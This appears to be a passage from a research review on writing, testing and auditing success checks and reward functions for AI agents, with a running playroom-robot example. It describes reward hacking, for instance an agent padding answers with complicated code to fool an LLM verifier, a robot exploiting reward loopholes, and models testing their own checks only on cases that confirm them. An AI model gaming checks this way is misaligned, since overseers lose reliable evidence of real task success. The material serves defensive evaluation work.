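|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Which functions the agent called, and with what arguments | 95 | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| State | The agent's actions or the state they produced, such as a shop's order records | 80 | 27.7% | 85.2% |
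| Code | A change to a piece of software | 47 | 40.2% | 90.6% |

A model's score is the percentage of valid solutions its checks accept, plus the percentage of invalid solutions they reject, minus 100. Each task has equal weight in both percentages. Kimi K3's checks, for example, accepted 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 83.2% of invalid ones, so its score is 70.2 + 83.2 − 100 = 53.4. Perfect checks would score 100. A check that always gives the same verdict scores 0, because one percentage is 100 and the other is 0. Unlike OMNI-EPIC's 72.7% agreement with human raters, the two percentages show whether the checks more often reject valid solutions or accept invalid ones.

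All 19 models worked in the same harness, the software that manages a model's tool use, and scored between 10.6 (Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini) and 62.1 (GPT-6 Astra). Every model's checks were better at rejecting invalid solutions (79.2% to 96.3%) than at accepting valid ones (21.1% to 70.2%). Changing the harness to Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 54.0 to 66.2, the best result of all, while changing it to Codex lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 52.9 to 26.2.

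State tasks most resemble the playroom, and on these tasks every model's checks accepted less than half of the valid solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol's checks accepted none of the attacks, but they accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions.

Much of this strictness came from checks that rejected every solution to their task. In the detailed records for nine models, such checks caused between 87.9% and 96.0% of wrong rejections. In four sets of runs with GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 of the 222 checks rejected everything. Such a check correctly rejects every invalid solution, so it raises the model's rejection rate even though it is useless. An owner could detect it by running it on a single known success.

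### Why the models' own tests missed the errors

Yin and colleagues read 16 faulty checks and the records of how the models had written them. In eight cases, the model's tests passed because they used only solutions that the faulty rule allowed. Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing. For example, one task asked for a repair to Django, a widely used web framework. The check rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`, although the task allowed such changes and the reference repair made one. The model tested the check with a repair to a different file, so the test passed.

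In the other eight cases, the model never saw its check accept a complete correct solution, and it admitted in its final message that testing was incomplete. One of these checks had to recognise an order containing three office items. Its keyword list left out headphones, so it counted only two items and rejected all nine valid solutions. Another check listed the operations a bank's agent could use but omitted a harmless query that the task allowed. The researchers chose these cases to explain failures, so the even split does not show how common each pattern is.

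A playroom check could fail in the same way. Suppose a model writes the check only for a robot that carries the balls, with a rule that the gripper must have touched each ball near the bin. If the robot also carries the balls in the model's test attempt, the test will pass, and more attempts of that kind won't reveal the mistake. Invalid attempts won't reveal it either. A robot that leaves the balls on the floor also breaks the rule, so the check correctly rejects the attempt, but for a bad reason. The mistake shows up only when the check rejects a different kind of success, such as throwing the balls in.

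More reasoning effort barely changed GPT-6 Astra's score, which rose 0.5 points in one harness and fell 1.3 in another. In the first harness, the extra effort led the model to use all 20 of its allowed test runs in the environment on 77 of 127 tasks, up from 4. Carrying out the task seems more useful than thinking about it. For a shop exchange, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code performed the correct exchange, recorded the resulting state and wrote a check that accepted all nine valid solutions. In the common harness, it only predicted the result of the exchange, and its check accepted none of the nine.

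A related study suggests that a model's check of its own work is much more informative when it finds an error. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. The agents almost always checked their first complete solution. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.43% of wrong solutions, and only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct. These agents were checking one solution each, which is easier than writing a check for all solutions, so a model's report that its goal program passed tests the model wrote is weak evidence that the program is correct.

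### Auditing the tests themselves

The test cases and their expected verdicts can also be wrong. Yin and colleagues therefore put the original benchmarks' checks and their own test cases through six tests, which they call Verifier4Verifier:

1. Replay runs the original check on every test case and compares its verdict with the expected one.
2. Repeatability runs it again from the same starting state, and the verdict must not change.
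3. Provenance links every recorded verdict to the exact test case and version of the check that produced it.
4. Input-label consistency looks for cases that give the check identical information but have opposite expected verdicts.
5. Trivial baselines confirm that the cases would expose a check that accepts everything, rejects everything or accepts only the reference solution.
6. Mutation testing changes one rule in the check, after which at least one test case must get a different verdict.

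This audit led them to remove 45 of the 267 original tasks, or about 17%, for defects in human-made material. Thirty-five of these tasks relied on the same program for reading test results, which counted skipped tests as passed. Five had answer keys that contradicted the rules for default values. The remaining five had smaller faults, including one check that treated a browser's failure to start as a success. Because one bug accounted for most of the removals, the 17% is a poor estimate of how often people make mistakes when writing checks, but it shows that one mistake in shared code can affect many tasks.

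Mutation testing is especially useful to an owner because it finds gaps in a set of tests. Suppose we change the repaired playroom program by deleting the condition that a ball in the gripper does not count. The attempt that ends with a held ball then scores 3 instead of 2, so the tests catch the change. If we instead delete the upper limit `z < 0.3`, all seven totals stay the same, because no attempt ends with a loose ball above the rim. The tests therefore do not check that limit. An eighth attempt, in which the third ball is flying over the bin at step 200, would fill the gap.

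All 222 remaining tasks passed the six tests. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that some expected verdicts may still be wrong, since an original check and a test case can be based on the same misunderstanding of the task.

### Requiring test material with every goal

Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, had a language model invent tasks for its own training, and made test material part of each task. Their format, Code-as-Task, has four parts:

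- an instruction in prose
- a verification function, which is a success check in code
- an example solution, also in code
- three failure cases, which are attempts that should not pass.

The system runs the solution and the three failure cases through the verification function, and keeps the task only if the solution passes and all three failure cases fail. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to compare three versions of this filter. When the function only had to run without crashing, 47.7% of tasks passed the filter. Also requiring the example solution to pass reduced this to 9.5%, and adding the failure cases reduced it to 5.2%.

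One of the researchers examined 50 attempts at surviving tasks in a simulated shop to see what each version of the filter let through. Requiring a solution removed many impossible tasks, such as returning an order that did not exist. But it increased the number of attempts that passed without doing what the instruction asked, because a filter that tests only a success favours lenient functions, which accept almost any solution. Some functions passed an agent that did nothing. Once the filter also tested failures, none of the 50 attempts passed wrongly in this way.

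These faults were the opposite of those in VerifierBench, where checks were mostly too strict and no filter removed the ones that accepted nothing. Together, the two studies are a practical reason to test every goal program on at least one success and several failures. Testing only on successes would miss a program that accepts everything, and testing only on failures would miss one that rejects everything.

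Many surviving tasks still had incomplete instructions. For example, the instruction might be "Help me return one of my latest orders" when the function accepted only a particular order. The filter cannot catch this because it compares the three pieces of code only with each other, not with the prose. Similarly, an owner's goal program can pass all its own tests and still not match the request. Training on the filtered tasks nevertheless raised the model's average success on existing test tasks in four environments from 12.0% to 23.5%.

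### Eight sanity checks from autonomous driving

Tests of a reward function can also examine how it trades one outcome against another. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that train simulated cars by reinforcement learning, ten of them in detail. They proposed eight checks:

1. Look for unsafe reward shaping. At least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded ways of driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane, as well as results.
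2. Compare the reward's ranking of two attempts with a ranking that people agree on.
3. Work out how much risk the reward tolerates.
4. Look for loopholes in what trained agents do. If an attempt with the bad behaviour earns more than the same attempt without it, the reward probably has one.
5. Look for missing attributes, such as passenger comfort.
6. Look for redundant attributes. Separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs, for instance, count the same damage twice.
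7. Ask whether the designers tuned the reward by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process had done so.
8. Check that the description of the task is complete. Only one of the ten publications fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an attempt.

A reward that fails any of checks 1 to 4 has a fault, while a reward that fails one of the others may have one. Trial and error is on the list because it can fit a reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training. Knox and colleagues accept it for tuning shaping terms when the true goal is stated separately. The same exception is the best defence of Eureka, which revises rewards by trial and error against a fixed measure of success.

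For check 2, the researchers compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions for which they could estimate both totals gave the crashing car a higher total reward. This usually happens because the car collects reward for speed or distance at every step, and the collision penalty is too small to cancel it.

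The other two functions ranked the pair correctly, so check 3 asks how likely a crash would have to be before the reward favoured staying parked. One of them, which Isele and colleagues designed in 2018 for crossing an intersection, gives −0.01 at each step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a parked car waits out the 20-second time limit. The totals are then:

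- success: 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8
- crash halfway: 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1
- parked: 100 × (−0.01) = −1.

Let p be the chance of success at which driving and staying parked have the same expected total:

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), so p = 9.1 ÷ 10.9 ≈ 0.835

At that point the car completes about 5.06 crossings for every crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long and a crash happens halfway along one, so the car travels (5.06 + 0.5) × 20 ≈ 110 metres per collision. Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked under this reward, even for a car that crashes every 120 metres.

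The same equation gives the penalty needed to repair the reward. With a collision penalty of c, the point of indifference is (c − 0.9) ÷ 1.8 successful crossings per crash. To require 1,000 successful crossings per crash, the penalty would have to be about 1,801 instead of 10.

Even the most cautious of the nine reward functions would favour a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17, by the researchers' rough estimate. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply. A large crash penalty could teach an unskilled car never to move, but Knox and colleagues argue that a better starting policy, or a penalty that grows during training, can solve this without changing the true goal.

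The same kind of calculation applies to the playroom's penalty for tipping the bin. Suppose the penalty is 4 and a tipped bin ends the attempt with no balls binned. A robot that tips the bin with probability q and otherwise bins all three balls averages 3(1 − q) − 4q, which is positive until q reaches 3/7. A robot that tips the bin in 40% of its attempts therefore scores higher on average than one that stands still. If the owner would rather keep such a robot switched off, the penalty needs to be larger.

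### Scoring agreement with a person's ranking

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient combines many such comparisons into one number. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define it by comparing two rankings of the same attempts, one from a person and one from the reward's totals:

(P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the two rankings order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. For the 12 pairs in the playroom, the draft has P = 3, Q = 3, X = 6 and Y = 0, so it scores 0, while the repaired program scores 1.

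The attempts can also have uncertain outcomes. In the researchers' example, a successful drive earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise averages 4, so it ranks above the parked car, but most people would rank the two the other way. The two rankings match on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67. Potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient in runs that never end, as long as the attempts in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

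Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners tried the coefficient in a small grid world, where an agent has to drink before it can eat. In each round they saw two reward functions and chose the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 attempts. When they had only the functions, the ranking and videos of the attempts, 65% of their choices were the function that trained better agents. This rose to 93% when they also had the coefficient, and to 95% when they had a plot of the two rankings as well. One participant wrote that "it is very hard to just look at the reward function" and predict the outcome. The functions were simple sums over hunger and thirst and the readers were specialists, which is a reason to be cautious about audits that rely on reading alone.

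The study tested the coefficient in favourable conditions. The "expert" ranking came from the task's true measure of success, so it contained no human error, and the study did not count the time spent ranking attempts. A separate study in Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, was closer to real design work. Another 11 practitioners used a human expert's preferences to adjust eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see the totals for each pair of attempts, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained with those six participants' final rewards landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained with the other five's. With groups this small, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The work was laborious either way, averaging 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without.

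A high coefficient can hide a serious fault because it weights every pair equally. Suppose the owner of the playroom tests the three successes against 20 failures, and the draft orders every pair correctly except the three that involve the loop worth 25. The coefficient is (57 − 3) ÷ 60 = 0.9. But training pushes the agent towards the highest total, so the loop matters more than the other 19 failures. Checking the highest-scoring failure as well as the coefficient would reveal this fault.

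### Attempts that nobody listed

Tests cover only the attempts that someone thought of, so an agent that searches for whatever scores well in training can find failures they missed. *Gaia2* (2026) describes a verifier for language-model agents whose developers tested it on reference actions altered in ways that should or should not change the verdict. When they used an early version as a training reward, an agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code, which led the language model that did part of the verification to pass answers it should have failed. The developers discovered the problem only because the agent had exploited it, and they fixed it by adding a check on style.

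One response is to search for cheats on purpose. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) has one model repeatedly attack a success check while another repairs it. This produces attacks that a person writing tests might never think of. But the search has to stop somewhere, and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) notes that other exploits can still work after one is blocked.

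Static analysis can cover part of what such a search leaves out. The repaired playroom program's total can never exceed 3, the number of balls. Honest play earns 3, so no cheat can earn more, even one nobody has listed. But a cheat might still earn as much, because the program, like the draft, never checks which way up the bin is. The program measures from the centre of the bin's floor. If the robot turns the bin upside down and sets the three balls on its upturned base, they lie just above that point and outside the gripper. The program gives this attempt 3, even though it passes all seven tests.

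## Having people review the goal: code compared with prose

A parent who reads the repaired playroom program could notice that it doesn't check whether the bin is upright, and so foresee that the robot might set three balls on an upside-down bin. Only experiments can show whether people actually notice such gaps. Most of the evidence comes from temporal logic, whose users have long claimed that people can read its formulas.

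### Judging the rules of a game

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 adults to judge rules for a blue team playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were formulas in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numerical thresholds and time limits to operators such as "always" and "eventually". The blue agents had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red agents, which never moved. Each participant judged a random 30 of 60 cases. A case consisted of a starting map and a set of rules, and there were three possible answers:

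- The rules are valid, because every plan that follows them wins.
- They are invalid, because no plan can follow them.
- They are invalid, because a plan can follow them and still lose.

Suppose the rules require an agent to reach the flag by step 20 and be home by step 40, but don't mention the red agents. Many plans that follow these rules win, but a plan that runs into a red agent follows them too, so the third answer is correct. Similarly, a reviewer of the playroom program has to check whether bad attempts could score as well as good ones.

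Participants answered an average of 13.6 of the 30 cases correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would score about 33%. Half of the cases were valid, so a person who approved everything would score about 50%, more than the average participant.

Participants also leaned towards approval, accepting both valid rules and rules that allowed a loss more often than not. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. To illustrate the effect of such a bias, suppose that 20 of 100 goal programs are faulty, and that a reviewer approves 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the faulty ones. The reviewer approves 72 sound programs and 12 faulty ones, so one in seven approved programs is faulty, compared with one in five before the review.

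Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. They were more confident in their correct answers, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 participants who knew formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, were very confident in both their right and wrong answers. Familiarity with these methods correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28).

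The rules appeared as raw formulas, as indented English text that spelled out every symbol, or as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. Neither did the length of the rules (17 to 49 symbols) or how deeply they were nested. Since spelling out the symbols in English didn't significantly improve accuracy, the harder part seems to be thinking through everything that a set of rules allows.

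Siu and colleagues also examined how 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 supported the claim that temporal logic is interpretable. Three cited social science to support their approach, but none built its findings into their methods. None of the 25 tested whether anyone other than the authors could interpret the specifications.

### Making reviewers produce examples

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also called *STL*, tested whether people judge rules better after working with them. In this simpler game, one blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps and keep its distance from stationary red players. Each of the 55 participants judged ten cases as valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50%.

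A control group only judged the rules. Two other groups first had to draw paths on the map that followed the rules. They drew three winning paths before answering "valid" and one losing path before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, software rejected any path that broke the rules.

Accuracy was 62% in the control group, 66% among those who drew paths without feedback and 67% among those who drew them with feedback. These differences were not significant. Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%, which Hurley and colleagues consider unacceptable for most real uses. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40.

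The paths people drew help explain the lack of improvement. Without feedback, 34% broke the rules. But when the rules were invalid, people who wrongly approved them were more likely to have drawn paths that followed the rules than people who correctly rejected them. So a reviewer can understand a set of rules well enough to draw three good paths and still miss that it also permits a bad one.

One participant did better by imagining a robot that wanted to be caught and looking for ways the rules would allow that. Hurley and colleagues suggest training reviewers to find such edge cases, or having software show them these cases. STL suits the software approach because a program can calculate how narrowly a path satisfies a formula, and paths that only just satisfy it are worth a reviewer's attention.

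### Misreading "until" and forgetting "always"

The capture-the-flag task requires people both to understand the rules and to work out their consequences. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested understanding more directly in *Little Tricky Logic*. They asked students in an applied logic course, and researchers who had used linear temporal logic, to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

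| Participants | Wrong when translating formulas into English | Wrong when translating English into formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

About half of the 57 students misread "until". The formula "(not in₂) U in₁" requires ball 1 to go into the bin at some point, but a reader who makes this mistake thinks it also accepts a robot that leaves both balls on the floor. The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Someone who wants the bin to stay upright might write just "upright", which applies only to the first step.

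Writing was harder than reading in every group, which is a reason to have a language model write the formula and a person check it. But these were single short formulas, and even the researchers misread 15% of them.

Operator names also caused confusion. One version of the notation used "after" to mean "in the next step", but in everyday English "after" can mean any later time. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator "next_state", and their data suggest that the new name helped.

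### How much carries over to Python

Some of these mistakes are unlikely with a short Python function. The playroom program has no "until" operator, and many more people know Python than temporal logic. A reviewer can also run the program on a recorded attempt instead of working out the result by hand.

Other difficulties probably do carry over. A Python check still accepts attempts that its reader never imagined, and putting the rules into English did not solve that problem for temporal logic. Readers may also trust names too much. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which computer scientists trained in Z, a formal specification language, tended to reason informally about real things when a specification referred to them. The faulty OMNI-EPIC program could lead readers into the same mistake, because its variable `cube_distance_to_target_zone` holds the robot's distance to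 the zone, not the cube's.

A reward function is harder to understand than a success check, because the reader has to work out which behaviour earns the largest total. Text2Reward, GRACE and InterEvolve all describe their code as interpretable or inspectable, but none tested this on readers. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) noted that there was no comprehensive way to assess how well people understand a reward.

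The closest direct test is the study described earlier, in which practitioners without the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient chose correctly between pairs of simple reward functions 65% of the time. Muslimani and colleagues report that 55% of the participants in that condition did no better than chance, while three chose correctly every time. Six participants spent longer without the coefficient than with it and still chose less accurately. An owner therefore cannot assume that a specialist who studies a reward function carefully will judge it correctly.

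### Four numbers that experts got wrong

People who write a reward have an advantage over a reviewer, because they know what they meant. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 30 people with reinforcement learning experience had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent had to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Participants set the reward as four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and could also choose the learning algorithm and its settings.

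Fifty-three percent of the participants submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, though most of these rewards worked in some layouts of the world. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards produced the correct optimal policy, but only 47% did with food and water in opposite corners. A reviewer who pictures only one layout could therefore approve a reward that fails in another.

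The main cause was that participants rated how good each situation was and forgot that the agent adds up rewards over time. Most of them (83%) described their choices in this way, while only 30% mentioned accumulation. One participant chose these numbers:

- hungry and thirsty: −1
- hungry but not thirsty: 0.3
- thirsty but not hungry: −0.35
- neither: 1.

Under this reward, the best policy is to stay by the water and drink forever, even though each number looks reasonable. The agent gets 0.3 on most steps there, whereas a trip to the food risks walking back thirsty at −1 per step. A reviewer who reads a reward one term at a time can miss this kind of problem, for example with the holding bonus in the playroom draft.

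Through trial and error, many participants overfit their rewards, fitting them too closely to a particular algorithm or its settings. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice when Booth and colleagues retested both with standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, one participant's discarded reward led to 138,092 steps without hunger over all of training, compared with 1,031 for their final choice.

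The researchers also trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the results. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one. A reviewer cannot see this sensitivity in the reward's text, so a review should cover the training settings as well as the program.

### Why shorter code is not always clearer

Researchers sometimes measure the code instead of testing readers. *Text2Touch* compares generated rewards for a robot hand that rotates objects with a reward that experts wrote for the same task. It counts variables and lines of code, and also reports Halstead volume, a measure of program size based on the total number of operators and operands and how many of them are distinct.

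| Reward | Variables read | Lines of code | Halstead volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 66 | 111 | 2,576 |
| Best from each of five language models | 5–12 | 24–43 | 211–994 |

On average, the generated programs used about a tenth of the variables and a quarter of the lines. *Text2Touch* presents this as an improvement in interpretability but did not test it with readers. A shorter program takes less time to read, but in both STL experiments, neither the number of symbols nor the depth of nesting significantly predicted mistakes.

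A program can also be short because it leaves something out. The generated rewards' values had correlations of only 0.30 to 0.47 with the expert reward's, so they were not just shorter versions of it. In simulation, policies trained with them rotated objects faster than the expert version, but their attempts ended sooner, after about 23 to 24 seconds compared with 27. On the real hand, their attempts lasted longer than the expert version's, so the missing variables may not have mattered, but counting lines or variables can't show whether they did.

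The playroom rule "+1 whenever a ball enters the bin" is likewise shorter than the reward machine that replaced it, but it has a loophole. A short program can also hide complexity, as when its only line calls a language model to make the judgment.

### Prose and the model that applies it

Prose can express things that are awkward to code. The playroom's owner might write, "Put the balls in the bin so that nobody trips over them. If the dog is playing with one, leave it." A parent can compare this with their own wishes in seconds. In code, the exception for the dog would need a new predicate and a decision about whether a ball counts if the dog drops it at step 190. The stated purpose of preventing trips also covers cases nobody listed. If the robot fills the bin and leaves it in a dark doorway, the repaired program still gives 3, but a judge that considers the purpose could fail the attempt.

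The reviewer cannot tell from the prose whether the judge would do so. The repeated trials described earlier also showed that a judge can reverse its verdict when given the same input again.

A judge that gives the same verdict eight times may still give a different one later. If it passes a borderline attempt nine times in ten, it has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of passing it eight times in a row, and a reviewer might then think the case was settled. But if the agent made 10,000 such attempts during training, the judge would fail about 1,000 of them. An agent can also learn to exploit a judge, as the next section describes.

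A reviewer can sometimes use this inconsistency to find gaps in the prose. If a judge passes the same attempt in some trials and fails it in others, such as one that leaves a ball on the rim, the prose may be unclear about that case, and the owner could add a sentence about the rim. But if the judge passes the attempt every time and the owner would not, repeating the trial won't reveal the disagreement, and the owner has to look at the attempt itself.

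A rubric, which divides a goal into separate criteria, may make a judge more reliable. In Parac and Ardon's experiments, agents learned much better when a vision-language model answered questions about single facts than when it judged the whole task. But as the questions become more specific, the rubric becomes more like a list of predicates and more likely to miss a case that the goal's purpose would cover.

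It is also unclear whether people review prose more accurately than code. In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, participants liked the English version of the rules but judged it no more accurately than the formulas. The English was a literal translation of the formulas, so the result is only weak evidence of how well people would review ordinary instructions.

### Learned rewards have no text to review

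A learned reward network is much harder to review than code or prose. It computes a reward from data such as an image, using weights set during training. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained such networks on known rewards and then tried to discover what rules the networks had learned.

In one grid world, a goal square appeared in one of two corners, and the true reward was 1 when the agent covered it. The researchers made a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the network's output, and guessed from it that the network had instead learned to give 1 whenever no goal was visible. The two rules agree on ordinary attempts because the agent hides the goal by standing on it.

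To test their guess, the researchers edited the images by hand. When they removed the goal, the network output about 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal and the agent covered one of the two, the network output about 0. A similar network in the playroom might reward any image with no balls visible on the floor, including one where the robot has pushed them under a rug. Someone could read a rule like this in a line of code, but the researchers needed a saliency map, a guess and edited images to find the one in their network.

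A network trained on the video game Seaquest relied on the score display at the edge of the screen. A network for Breakout attended to the ball instead, because Breakout updates its displayed score one step after the reward.

Finding a strange rule in a reward does not show that the rule will cause harm. Agents trained on the odd grid-world reward did almost as well as those trained on the true one, even in a world with two goals. Michaud and colleagues note that the reward would fail badly in a world with an object that removed the goals, because the agent would head for that object. They knew of no earlier work that applied neural-network interpretability methods to rewards, so later tools may do better.

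Reviewers can also help correct a learned reward without understanding the network. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a system that explains which features of a task its learned reward leaves underspecified and asks the user for corrective demonstrations. The tasks included moving a mug while keeping it upright and away from a laptop.

### A combined review

Reviewers can combine code, prose and examples, because each may reveal faults that the others don't show. The table applies this combination to the change from the playroom draft to the repaired program, and shows how far researchers have tested each part on people.

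| Part of the review | In the playroom | Tested on people? |
|---|---|---|
| A prose statement of intent | "Put the balls in the bin so that nobody trips over them, and leave the bin upright." | Partly. Reviewers in both STL studies knew the intent and still made many errors, but neither study compared reviews with and without it. |
| The code and a list of the variables it reads | Positions of the balls and bin, and what the gripper holds | Partly. Practitioners chose correctly between simple reward functions 65% of the time, but the study did not use generated Python. |
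| Example attempts, a ranking of them and a measure of agreement | Three balls in an upright bin and three on an upturned one both score 3. | Yes, in small studies. The measure of agreement raised correct choices to 93%. |
| A list of changes | Three of the seven test attempts have lower totals, from 25 to 1 in one case and from 3 to 2 in two. | No |

The owner should write the statement of intent before seeing the code, so that the code does not influence it. The reviewer can then look for words in the statement that match no variable in the list. "Upright" is one such word, because the program never reads the bin's orientation.

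The examples should include the failure with the highest score and attempts that only just pass, such as one where a ball's centre is a millimetre inside the bin. The reviewer's own ideas should not be the only source of examples, since drawing their own paths did not significantly help people in the follow-up STL study. It also helps to show reviewers a coefficient that summarises how well the program agrees with the ranking. In the spacecraft study, Muslimani and colleagues found that practitioners who saw this coefficient reported a 30% lower workload.

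The list of changes should cover the code and its results. It is quicker to review than the whole program, and saves more time when a language model revises a goal many times. If the goal uses a model judge, the list should also record any change of model, because verdicts can change even when the prose stays the same.

Sometimes the owner has to choose between two versions of the goal. Siu and colleagues suggest asking reviewers which of several sets of rules is valid, because reviewers tend to approve whatever they see. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), people don't have to read formulas at all. They label example attempts and answer questions in plain language, and the system works out the formula. For the playroom, one question might be, "Does a ball count if it goes in and bounces out again?" The method still needs a study with human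 users.

An owner can also test how reliable a reviewer's approval is by including programs with known faults in the review, such as one with no upper limit on a ball's height. A reviewer who approves six in ten of these misses faults at the same rate as the reviewer in the earlier calculation, who approved 12 of the 20 faulty programs.

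## Training an agent on goal code and recognising failure

Some faulty goal programs will get past both the tests and the reviewers, and the fault will appear only in a trained agent's behaviour. An owner can still catch it early by recording the right things during training.

### What to record

Suppose the robot trains on the original playroom draft, which gives +1 each time a ball enters the bin and +0.1 for every step the gripper holds a ball. The invented log below shows averages per attempt at three points in training. An attempt passes a separate success check if all three balls are in the bin, and out of the gripper, at step 200.

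| Point in training | Total reward | Reward for entering | Reward for holding | Attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0% |
| Middle | 7.1 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 12% |
| End | 37.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 0% |

The pass rate shows that training is failing, although the total reward alone would suggest that it is going well. The separate terms show where the reward comes from, and a recording of one late attempt shows how the robot earns it without passing. The robot holds a single ball and keeps dipping it into the bin.

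The success measure has to carry information that the reward doesn't. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for language models that train on a verifier's pass-or-fail verdicts. The same verifier could accept only correct responses in one situation and some wrong ones in another. It gives the same rewards in both, so training runs the same way and leaves the same record, even if that record includes every response, verdict and gradient. An alarm that uses only this record will therefore go off equally often in both. To tell them apart, someone has to check some of the accepted responses by other means.

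Moya and colleagues also work out when the reward rises while the share of correct responses falls. Let p be the share of responses the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 10% to 30%, the reward rises but the share of correct responses falls from 45% to 42%. In general, this share falls whenever p times the rate of increase of q exceeds (1 − q) times the rate of increase of p.

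The success check above is only partly independent of the repaired playroom program, because both use the same `in_bin` test and so both accept three balls on an upturned bin. Someone has to watch recordings to notice this. If 5% of passing attempts are cheats, a random sample of 20 recordings will include none of them 36% of the time, and getting that chance below 5% requires 59 recordings. Watching the attempts with the highest reward helps when a cheat earns more than honest play, but putting the balls on an upturned bin earns the same reward of 3.

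### Reward flooding and other common faults

Wang and colleagues studied how generated rewards fail in training, mainly in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In one of them, DoorKey-8×8, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and the environment gives a reward only at the goal. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote Python functions that added rewards along the way. The researchers then examined 49 functions that had gone through revision, from these and other environments, and assigned each a main fault:

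- Reward flooding (23 functions) means that a reward given at every step outweighs the reward for finishing.
- A misread interface (17 functions) means that the code misuses the environment's actions or variables. For example, it may treat action 0 as a compass direction when it means "turn left", or read a field that does not exist.
- Weak shaping (1 function) means that the added rewards are too small to guide the agent.

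The other eight had mixed faults or none. The researchers assigned these labels themselves, and labels from a second language model matched 35 of the 49.

In one case of flooding, the function gave +0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of attempts. Training used a discount factor of 0.99, so the small bonuses from walking forward for ever could add up to 0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 2, about twice the reward for reaching the goal.

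To find such faults automatically, the researchers trained an agent on each function for a trial of 500 attempts and compared the results with fixed thresholds:

| Warning | Average reward | Success rate | Other condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Above 0.5 | Below 20% | – |
| Weak shaping | Below 0.1 | Below 10% | – |
| Plateau | – | Between 10% and 70% | More than 1,000 attempts, with a rise of less than 5 points |

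The plateau warning could not appear in a trial of 500 attempts. After each trial, the language model received its code, the results, any warnings and a fixed list of common faults, and revised the function. It could make up to three revisions before the agent's full training of 3,000 attempts. The table shows average success after full training on DoorKey-8×8 and on KeyCorridor, another task with several stages.

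| Reward | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Model's first draft | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised with results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised with results and the fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised with results, list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Written by a person | 100.0% | 29.2% |

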